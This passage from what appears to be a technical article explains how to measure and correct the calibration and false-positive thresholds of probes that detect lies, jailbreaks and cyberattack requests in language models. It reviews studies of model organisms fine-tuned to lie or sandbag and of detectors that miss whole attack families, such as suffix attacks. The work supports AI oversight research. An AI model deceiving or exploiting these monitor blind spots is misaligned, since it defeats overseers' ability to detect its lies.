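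The choice of bins affects ECE. If we put all ten replies from the table in one bin, the average stated probability is 52% and the observed share is 50%, so the ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.02 because errors in opposite directions cancel. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is never smaller than this gap between the base rate and the average stated probability. A large gap therefore proves miscalibration, but a probe with a small gap can still be miscalibrated.

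ECE is also too high on small samples, because the observed share in each bin varies by chance. With ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would have an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 examples and about 0.02 on 3,000.

A more basic problem is that a useless forecast can have a perfect ECE. If we ignore the replies and give each one a probability of 50%, that matches the observed share of lies, so the ECE is 0. This forecast can't distinguish lies from honest replies, so its AUROC is 0.5, yet its ECE is better than that of the probe in the table, whose AUROC is 0.74.

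### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score avoids this problem by comparing each probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In the table, the three honest replies at 10% contribute 0.01 each, and the lie at 10% contributes 0.81. The average over all ten replies is 0.22. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the probe is now slightly better.

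When every example in a bin has the same stated probability, as here, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = π(1 − π) − discrimination + miscalibration

The term π(1 − π) is the score of a forecast that always states the base rate, π. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each bin's observed share and π, and miscalibration is the average squared distance between each bin's observed share and its stated probability. For the table, the score is 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.22. Replacing the three stated probabilities with 25%, 50% and 75% would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.20, and only a better ranking could lower it further.

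*Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score includes a discrimination term. The score also depends on the base rate, π. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a constant forecast of 0.1% has a seemingly excellent Brier score of about 0.001, but always forecasting the base rate gives π(1 − π), which is the same score.

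Log loss is the average of −ln p for lies and −ln(1 − p) for honest replies. It is 0.67 for the table and 0.69 for the constant forecast. As with the Brier score, the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, but confident errors increase log loss much more. If a probe assigns a lie a probability of 0.1%, the log loss on that example is 6.9, while the squared error can't exceed 1. If the probability assigned to a lie is exactly 0, the log loss is infinite, so Afrin and Shihab keep probabilities at least one in a million away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss on any example to 13.8.

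### Turning scores into better probabilities

Three common methods fit a new map from scores to probabilities without changing the probe's direction. This map should be fitted to labelled examples that were not used to train the probe. A probe separates its training examples unusually well, so a map fitted to them would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling divides every score by a positive number T, so the probability becomes σ(s/T). A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. AUROC doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order. Verdicts at a 50% threshold don't change either, because a score of 0 still becomes 50%. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a misplaced bias.

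Platt scaling fits both a slope and an offset:

p = σ(as + c)

When a is positive, AUROC stays the same, as it does under any change that keeps the scores in order. Verdicts at 50% can change, because the score threshold moves from 0 to −c/a. Afrin and Shihab rule out a reversed order by requiring a to be at least 0. Platt scaling is exactly right when the scores in each class are normal with equal spread, because the log-odds of a lie are then linear in s. If the spreads differ, the log-odds are not linear, and no choice of a and c fits at every score.

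Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function, averaging the labels of neighbouring examples wherever a lie scores lower than an honest example. In the six-example table used for AUROC, the scores from lowest to highest were 0.2 and 0.3 (honest), 0.4 (lie), 0.7 (honest), and 0.8 and 0.9 (lies). The lie at 0.4 and the honest example at 0.7 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression gives both a 50% probability of being a lie. The two lower examples get 0% and the two higher ones get 100%.

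The new tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, which raises AUROC from 8/9 to 17/18. The verdict on the honest example at 0.7 also changes, because its probability no longer exceeds 50%. But the improvement is on the examples used for fitting, and such ties can lower AUROC on new data. Two examples are also far too few to justify a probability of 0% or 100%. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling once there are more than about 1,000 examples, but is prone to overfitting on small datasets.

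### What a shift in scores does to probabilities

In the running example, the probability of a lie on source data is σ(2s − 2). On target data, where the means have risen to 1.5 and 3.5, the log-odds of a lie are

(s − 1.5)²/2 − (s − 3.5)²/2 = 2s − 5

so the correct probability is now σ(2s − 5). A score of 1.5 meant a 73% probability of a lie on source data but means only 12% on target data. A user who keeps the old formula would treat a probably honest reply as a probable lie.

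The table compares the old formula on both datasets with a constant forecast of 50%.

| | Source data | Target data, old formula | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Average stated probability | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

On the target data, the probe's probabilities score worse than the constant forecast on all three measures of probability, although it ranks examples as well as before. The discrimination part of the Brier score is 0.14 on both datasets, but the miscalibration part has risen from 0 to 0.14.

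Temperature scaling can't fix this. The old formula assigns log-odds of +1 to a score of 1.5, and dividing those log-odds by any positive T leaves the probability above 50%, while the correct probability is 12%. Platt scaling could fix it completely by subtracting 3 from the log-odds, but fitting that offset requires target data, as a later section explains.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

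When only the base rate changes, a user can correct the probabilities without any new labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a lie are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how much more common such a score is among lies than among honest replies. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of a lie = ln(π/(1 − π)) + log of the evidence

Moving from a base rate of π to π′ changes only the first term, so

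new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

If a probe calibrated on balanced data gives a reply a 95% probability of being a lie, the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The base-rate term is 0 for balanced data, but ln(1/999) ≈ −6.91 when one reply in a thousand is a lie. Adding this term gives corrected log-odds of −3.96, which is a probability of 1.9%.

Every example's log-odds move by the same amount, so AUROC doesn't change. Verdicts at 50% change because the threshold rises. In the running example, it rises to 4.45, as given earlier.

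The correction assumes that lies and honest replies each look as they did before, and that the original probabilities were calibrated. Small errors in the original probabilities can become large after the correction. For example, if an overconfident probe gives 99.9% where 95% would be right, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 1.9%.

Telling a language model the base rate does not reliably replace this calculation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models by telling them what share of the texts was AI-written and asking them to judge whether each text was. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the log-odds that a text is AI-written should rise by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for every text. Models without post-training shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, models in five of six families shifted too far.

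### How well calibrated real probes are

Published evidence on the calibration of probes is mixed. In the three studies below, the probes estimate the probability that a statement, answer or verdict is correct, rather than the probability that the model is lying.

Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on simple factual statements and tested them on other material. On statements joined by "and" or "or", they measured only AUROC, which was above 0.5 for every topic and probe. On question answering, they also measured the Brier score and ECE, using ten bins with equal numbers of examples for ECE. One question-answering test paired each of 2,850 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with a right and a wrong answer, and another used the model's own answers to trivia questions.

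The support vector machine with Platt scaling classified best and was the best calibrated in these question-answering tests. Bao and colleagues credit both its direction and the Platt scaling, which they fitted by five-fold cross-validation on the training statements, so each fold's scores came from a probe that had not seen those examples. They did not compare this probe with Platt-scaled versions of the others, so the scaling may account for much of its advantage in calibration. As in their tests mentioned earlier, worked examples in the prompts helped classification more than calibration, which improved only for this probe on the trivia questions.

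They used this probe to filter trivia answers. Of the answers it accepted, 64% were correct, and the published percentages imply that only about 20% of the rejected ones were. The share of correct answers was therefore above 50% in the accepted group and below 50% in the rejected group, which is encouraging for a probe trained on simple statements. But this is weak evidence of calibration, because the probe would have accepted the same answers whether it gave them probabilities of 51% or 99%.

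Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found much worse calibration. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and internet slang. They trained logistic-regression probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

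AUROC averaged 0.775 on textbook prose and fell by about 0.095 on the other styles. The probabilities were poorly calibrated everywhere. ECE averaged 0.341 over the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234.

| Mean ECE | Before scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
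| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Internet slang | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

Mishra and colleagues note that calibration error stayed above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration, in 15 of the 16 combinations even after Platt scaling. But they fitted the scaling on half of the held-out examples and tested it on the other half, which left about 100 test examples. With so few examples, even a perfectly calibrated probe would typically have a measured error above 0.05, so the 0.086 on textbook prose may be almost entirely noise. The errors before scaling are far too large for noise to explain.

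The researchers attribute the weaker result of isotonic regression to overfitting on a small sample. That is plausible with 100 examples, but the two methods performed almost equally on textbook prose and differed mainly on the other styles. They mention splitting only the textbook examples. If they reused the calibration map fitted to textbook prose for the other styles, part of the remaining error comes from that map failing to transfer.

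One of their examples shows the limits of any such map. For a question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues found that the most accurate cut-off on the probability was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one style won't transfer to another. But these differences make the practical problem look larger than it is. Using 0.5 instead of the best cut-off lowered accuracy for Llama-3-8B by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points, and the average loss over all 16 combinations was 4.4 points. When most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a large change in the cut-off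 can leave most verdicts the same. The researchers also chose the best layer separately for each style, so the four cut-offs may belong to different probes. They chose each cut-off on the same 200 examples that they used to measure its accuracy.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, reported better results. Their judges are language models that pick the better of two answers, and their probes estimate the probability that the judge's verdict is correct. They trained each probe on 4,000 examples by minimising the Brier score, then tested it on about 10,000 more from the same collections and on two benchmarks not used in training.

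| ECE for six judges | Probe | Judge's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, checkable answers | 0.018–0.075 | 0.074–0.213 |
| Familiar data, human preferences | 0.039–0.093 | 0.120–0.195 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 |

The probes' good calibration on JudgeBench is less impressive given that their AUROC there was only 0.52 to 0.71. The probe for Llama-70B, for example, had an ECE of 0.077 and an AUROC of 0.58. That judge was right about 66% of the time on the training collections and 64% on JudgeBench, so a constant forecast of 66% would have had a lower ECE, roughly 0.02.

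RewardBench is easier, and Llama-70B was right on 89% of it. The same constant forecast would have had an ECE of about 0.23 there, compared with the probe's 0.067. The probe evidently raised its probabilities on the easier material, though not far enough. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this is desirable where false confidence is harmful. A simpler explanation is that the base rate, which here is the judge's accuracy, changed. In that case the probes couldn't be relied on to stay conservative, because the same probe could be overconfident on material harder than its training data. The judges' stated confidence also did well on RewardBench by accident, because they nearly always stated high confidence and were usually right there.

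### Why the medical and judge probes differ

The medical probes were already miscalibrated on textbook prose, the style they were trained on, with an ECE of 0.19 to 0.27 before scaling. The change of style therefore can't explain most of their miscalibration. A change of base rate can't explain it either, because all the medical data were balanced.

Overfitting is a more likely cause. The medical probes had 800 training examples and between 2,304 and 4,096 weights. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training data perfectly, and logistic regression then keeps lowering its loss by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights limits this, but Mishra and colleagues used a standard penalty and did not tune it for calibration. The judge probes had five times as many examples, and their loss does not decrease when an output is pushed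 beyond 0 or 1.

Radharapu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training some probes with cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses. For Llama-70B on familiar questions with checkable answers, ECE was 0.150 with cross-entropy and 0.037 with the Brier score. But for the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B, the two losses gave about the same ECE on those questions. On RewardBench, cross-entropy gave Llama-70B the lower ECE (0.065 compared with 0.120), probably because overconfidence does little harm when the judge is usually right.

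The studies also differ in the size of the models, the number of test examples and what the probe predicts, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. A developer can still check for the most likely problem before the data shifts by plotting a reliability diagram on held-out source examples. If the probabilities are already poorly calibrated on these examples, they are unlikely to improve on a new dataset.

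## Measuring detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A user who can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms may not need calibrated probabilities. The user can instead fix the false-positive rate (FPR), often at 1%, and measure the probe's true-positive rate (TPR). For a lie-detection probe, measuring TPR at 1% FPR means setting the threshold so that only 1% of honest examples score above it, then finding the share of lies that score above it.

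### Setting the threshold from honest scores

To find this threshold, a developer scores a collection of honest replies and sorts the scores. With 1,000 replies, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, because ten replies, or 1%, score higher. This step requires no lies, which are much harder to collect than honest replies. The developer needs labelled lies only to measure how many score above the threshold.

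In the running example, 1% of the honest source scores exceed 2.33, so setting the threshold there gives an FPR of 1%. The lies score 2 on average, which is below the threshold, and the probe catches only 37% of them. Its AUROC is still 0.92 because AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range.

For normal scores with equal spread,

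TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

An AUROC of 0.75 then means that the probe catches 9% of lies. At 0.95 it catches 50%, and at 0.99 it catches 83%.

AUROC is a much weaker guide to detection when the honest scores and the lies' scores have different spreads. Suppose the honest scores and the AUROC of 0.92 stay the same, but the lies' scores have half the spread. Their mean must then be 1.58, and the probe catches 7% of the lies at 1% FPR. With double the spread, the mean is 3.16 and the probe catches 66%.

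Real probes can differ in the same way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. On data like their training data, two of these probes had almost the same AUROC (0.962 and 0.968), but at 1% FPR one caught 40% of the high-stakes cases and the other 68%.

Some researchers fix the TPR instead and report the FPR. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained lie detectors on one dataset and applied them to another. The detectors transferred reasonably well on Llama models, but on Qwen models a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful replies. If the scores for lies and for truthful replies are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 0.90, which would look respectable on its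 own.

### When the honest scores move

A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% FPR only on honest replies like those the developer used to set it. After the shift in the running example, 20% of honest replies score above that threshold, and the TPR rises from 37% to 88%. Raising the threshold to 3.83 brings the FPR back to 1% and the TPR back to 37%.

A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If all the scores fell by 1.5, the old threshold would flag fewer than one honest reply in 10,000 but would catch only 3% of the lies. Reviewers would soon complain about frequent false alarms, but they might take a detector that rarely flags anything as evidence that the model is honest.

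The meaning of "TPR at 1% FPR" depends on which data the researcher used to set the threshold. If the researcher used honest target examples, the figure measures how well the probe ranks the highest-scoring examples and leaves out any error from transferring a threshold from other data. If the researcher used other honest data, 1% is only the nominal rate, and the paper should also report the actual FPR on the honest target examples.

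The consequences are worst when lies are rare. Suppose a company's assistant writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies.

| Threshold of 2.33 | Source scores | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 37 | 88 |
| Honest replies flagged | about 1,000 | about 20,400 |
| Precision | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Even when the threshold works as intended, a reviewer reads about 28 flagged replies to find one lie. After the shift, the reviewer reads about 230. A stricter threshold raises precision, but the probe soon misses most of the lies. The threshold on the source scores would have to be about 4.2 for half of the flagged replies to be lies, and the probe would then catch 1.4% of all lies.

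The probe's scores on honest examples can also shift when the developer updates the language model but keeps the old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses evidence that such updates can preserve a probe's ranking of examples while the false-positive rate at a threshold set for 5% drifts away from that value.

### How many honest examples a 1% rate requires

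A 1% threshold depends on the few highest-scoring honest examples, so a small sample makes it unreliable. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for suspicious network traffic, uses a standard rule for choosing it. Sort n honest scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the target FPR and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 299 honest examples and a target of 1%, k is 297, which is the third-highest score. A new honest example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the ranking. Three of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 3/300, or 1%.

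That 1% is an average over all the samples of 299 that the developer might have drawn. For a particular sample, the true FPR has a 90% chance of being between about 0.3% and 2.1%, which correspond to TPRs of 22% and 49% in the running example. Two developers with the same probe could therefore report very different detection rates because they happened to collect different honest replies. With 999 honest examples, the range for the FPR narrows to about 0.5% to 1.6%. With fewer than 99, the rule can't provide a 1% threshold, because even the highest score is not high enough.

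Checking the FPR afterwards requires a separate set of honest examples. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on 300 of them. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1%, but not that it is 0.1% or zero. In general, no false alarms in n independent examples gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest examples with no false alarms. If the probe raises three false alarms in 300, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval extends from 0.2% to 2.9%.

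A developer who must guarantee a limit on the FPR has to choose a stricter threshold than one that just meets the limit on the examples used to set it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested this on monitors for AI agents. On two datasets, monitors that combined activations with observable features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds certified for an FPR of 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases. In one comparison of three monitors, the FPR at such thresholds was between 1.8% and 3.3%, so the safety margin used up much of the permitted 5%. Using more examples to set the threshold did not raise detection to the required level, because a larger sample makes the threshold more precise but does not make the monitor better at separating positive cases from benign ones.

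### Four lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and set the thresholds for three of them so that each flagged 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

The first of the three detectors, the Apollo-style probe, was trained on the openings of factual statements paired with prompts that called for honesty or deception. It scores a reply by averaging over the reply's tokens, excluding any reasoning. The second, a new probe called Did-You-Lie (DYL), reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer to whether it lied in its last message. The third, the Unrelated Questions detector, uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. A logistic regression classifies the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie.

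The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and the rest of the transcript, but not the system prompt. It graded from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying. The researchers counted a grade of 8 or more as a detection, a cut-off they chose by judgement instead of deriving it from Alpaca.

For prompted lies, the researchers used 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, for reasons such as pressure or role-play. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to have higher balanced accuracy on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

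For trained lies, they built 13 "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known hidden behaviour. They used two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately failing maths questions in English, and left out one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently enough. The models admitted the behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their replies. The researchers discarded samples in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, because by their definition a model that has merely learned to repeat a false sentence is not lying.

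| Median | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage because the researchers had selected samples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

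The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell by 0.33 and its AUROC by only 0.16. It is tempting to conclude that its threshold was in the wrong place for the new data. Rearranging the definition of balanced accuracy gives

TPR − FPR = 2 · balanced accuracy − 1

so a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest replies. But a 1% threshold would produce nearly the same result even if it had transferred perfectly. With normal scores of equal spread and an AUROC of 0.75, the probe catches about 9% of lies at a true FPR of 1%, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would raise balanced accuracy to about 0.68, but it would also flag 32% of honest replies. Splitting the loss into separation and threshold, as for ordinary accuracy, would blame the threshold for a strictness that the researchers chose deliberately.

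The prompted results are harder to explain. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 and a true FPR of 1% would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.66, but the reported median was 0.85. Either the lies' scores were spread more widely than the honest ones, or the threshold set on Alpaca flagged more than 1% of the honest trivia answers. The FPR on those answers would distinguish the two explanations.

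On the trained lies, DYL and the Apollo-style probe had the same median AUROC, 0.75. But DYL flagged lies about 30 points more often than honest replies (a balanced accuracy of 0.65), compared with 4 points for the Apollo-style probe. DYL's balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.85, when the model was prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to hide the user's gender. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened DYL, whereas the Apollo-style probe and Unrelated Questions already failed on the prompted version.

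The size of DYL's fall is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted medians as coming from the same models, but in their results for individual models, DYL scores 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models underlying the organisms. From those scores, the fall to 0.65 is larger than the table shows. The tests on trained lies were also small, with 80 control questions in the gender test and 50 in the sandbagging test. These are enough to show a large drop in balanced accuracy but far too few to check an FPR of 1%.

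### Percentiles over tokens and over replies

Apollo Research's 2025 paper reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this result only by setting the threshold as the published code does, which appears to differ from the paper's description.

The probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of the averages for honest replies. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores pooled from those replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

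The direction of the change is surprising because single tokens usually vary more than averages do, so a percentile over tokens should normally give a higher threshold and catch fewer lies. Here it must have given a lower one. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why, but differences in reply length could have this effect, because a long reply contributes many more tokens to the pool than a short one.

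Suppose 980 honest replies have 100 tokens each, with token scores that vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Another 20 honest replies have only five tokens each, and their average scores are spread evenly between 2.5 and 4.5. If the threshold is set so that 1% of reply averages exceed it, it is about 3.5, because the ten highest averages all come from short replies. If it is set so that 1% of all tokens exceed it, it is about 2.4, because the short replies supply only 100 of the 98,100 tokens. All 20 short replies average above 2.4, so applying the token threshold to reply averages gives an FPR of 2% instead of 1%.

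When a probe monitors an agent over a long task, developers should also set its threshold on complete honest runs of realistic length. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, with runs that averaged 16 turns. Its probes score each token the assistant writes and use the highest score for the whole run, so a longer run has more chances of producing a high score by accident. If one honest token in 100,000 exceeded the threshold and tokens were independent, a run of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a run of 100,000 tokens a 63% chance. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

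### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

The clearest measurements of what happens to a fixed FPR on new data come from a related task, jailbreak detection. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on four older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published attacks.

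Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The linear probe's false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 20%, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, it was between 15% and 26%. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, so most of these results point to a real shift.

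The likely cause is that 300 of the probe's 800 benign training examples also came from Dolly. The researchers removed duplicates, but the probe had still learned to give similar prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for real users. The low threshold also inflated the detection rate. At the Dolly threshold, the probe caught between 77% and 95% of attacks on average. When the researchers set the threshold on other prompts from ToxicChat, it caught between 40% and 71%.

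| Linear probe on | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Attacks caught at 5% FPR | FPR with the 5% Dolly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 0.363 | 0.705 | 0.198 |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.124 |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 0.286 | 0.506 | 0.166 |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 0.188 | 0.403 | 0.164 |

The 1% and 5% FPR columns use thresholds from ToxicChat, and the last column gives the FPR on ToxicChat. At 1% FPR, the probe caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, although its mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95. None of the other internal detectors averaged more than 42%. The nominal 1% is approximate, because the probe's measured rates came from two to six false alarms in 500 prompts.

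Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low detection. One is a ranking failure, in which the detector doesn't score attacks higher than benign prompts. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 on SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially built suffix to a harmful request, and it caught none of them at a 5% false-positive rate.

In an operating-point failure, a detector generally ranks attacks above benign prompts, but the attacks still score below the threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored benign and malicious examples, had an AUROC of 0.942 on the same family in Llama-2 but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them.

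For example, if every attack has the same score and 6% of benign prompts score higher, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts is above the attacks' score and catches none of them, while one that flags slightly more than 6% catches them all. A small change in the FPR limit could therefore make the detector look excellent or useless, so a researcher should plot the TPR over a range of low FPRs instead of reporting a single point.

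Resetting the threshold can fix a badly transferred threshold but not an operating-point failure. The threshold from Dolly was wrong for real users, and resetting it brought the FPR close to the intended rate. MTK's threshold was already right for real users, and lowering it would have pushed the FPR above the 5% limit. To catch the SAA attacks, the developer would have to accept more false alarms or build a detector that better separates those attacks from the highest-scoring benign prompts.

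Averages over attack families can hide these failures. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20% at 5% FPR. The attackers in this study did not try to evade the detectors, so the results don't measure how much harder detection becomes when they do.

### Deception probes with a weak ranking

Deception probes can also miss most lies simply because they rank lies and honest replies poorly. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the five deception probes had AUROCs of 0.571 to 0.722 on the two pooled collections of lies. At 1% FPR, they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the lies, while flagging replies at random would catch 1%. The best probe's 7.5% is close to the 7% that the formula for normal scores predicts from its AUROC, so its low detection comes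 from poor ranking. A better choice of threshold would not help, because the study set the threshold on the honest examples in the test itself.

The ranking of the probes depends on the metric. One with an AUROC of 0.696 caught 3.3% of the lies, and another with an AUROC of 0.685 caught 5.5%. This difference is a poor basis for choosing a probe, because it is only about nine lies out of 398 and the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring honest replies.

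One probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on the smaller of the two collections, which contains 27 honest replies. The study gives no TPR at 1% FPR for this collection. One false alarm among 27 replies is an FPR of 3.7%, so the collection is too small to show whether the probe would work at a strict threshold.

### How Google evaluated probes for Gemini

Google took a different approach for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did not fix an FPR. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. False alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless questions about security, count less than half as much as missed attacks. The published results fit the formula

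weighted error = (50 · FPR on ordinary prompts + 2 · FPR on hard negatives + 5 · share of attacks missed) / 57

where each of the three rates is an average over the relevant datasets.

A fixed FPR limits false alarms, whereas this formula weighs them against missed attacks. One more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts is acceptable if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. The formula also distinguishes between types of false alarm. A company may tolerate a warning on a harmless question about a famous data breach more readily than one on a request to fix a spreadsheet. A single FPR combines both kinds, so it depends on how many of each prompt the test contains.

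The researchers chose the threshold on validation data that differed from the test data. For instance, the ordinary short prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to coding in the validation set. The test results therefore include any loss in performance from applying the threshold to a different kind of data.

| | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.05% |
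| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The simple probe averages its scores over all of a prompt's tokens, so a short attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code has almost no effect on the average. The selected probe takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, so it can detect attacks in long prompts even though it was trained only on shorter ones.

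Taking a maximum can also cause the length problem described above. One of the other probes, which added up the highest token scores from 20 components, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones at the same threshold. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The weighted error is hard to interpret without the individual rates. One probe has an error of only 6.18% even though it misses 99% of attacks in long prompts. A detector that never flagged anything would have an error of just 5/57, or 8.8%, under the same formula. Kramár and colleagues publish the rate for each dataset as well as the total, so readers can see where a probe fails.

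They also used the probe as a first filter. They accepted its classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

A second check is especially useful when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, with one lie in a thousand replies and a threshold that holds the false-positive rate at 1%, the probe's precision is 3.6%. Suppose a second detector examines every flagged reply, clears 95% of the honest ones and confirms 90% of the lies. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, precision rises to 40%, and the two detectors together still catch 33% of all lies.

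## Correcting the threshold and the probabilities on new data

A user can often correct a misplaced threshold or misleading probabilities without retraining the probe. The choice of method depends on what target data the user has: only unlabelled examples, some examples known to be honest, a few labelled examples of both classes, or many. With less information, the user has to assume more about how the scores have changed.

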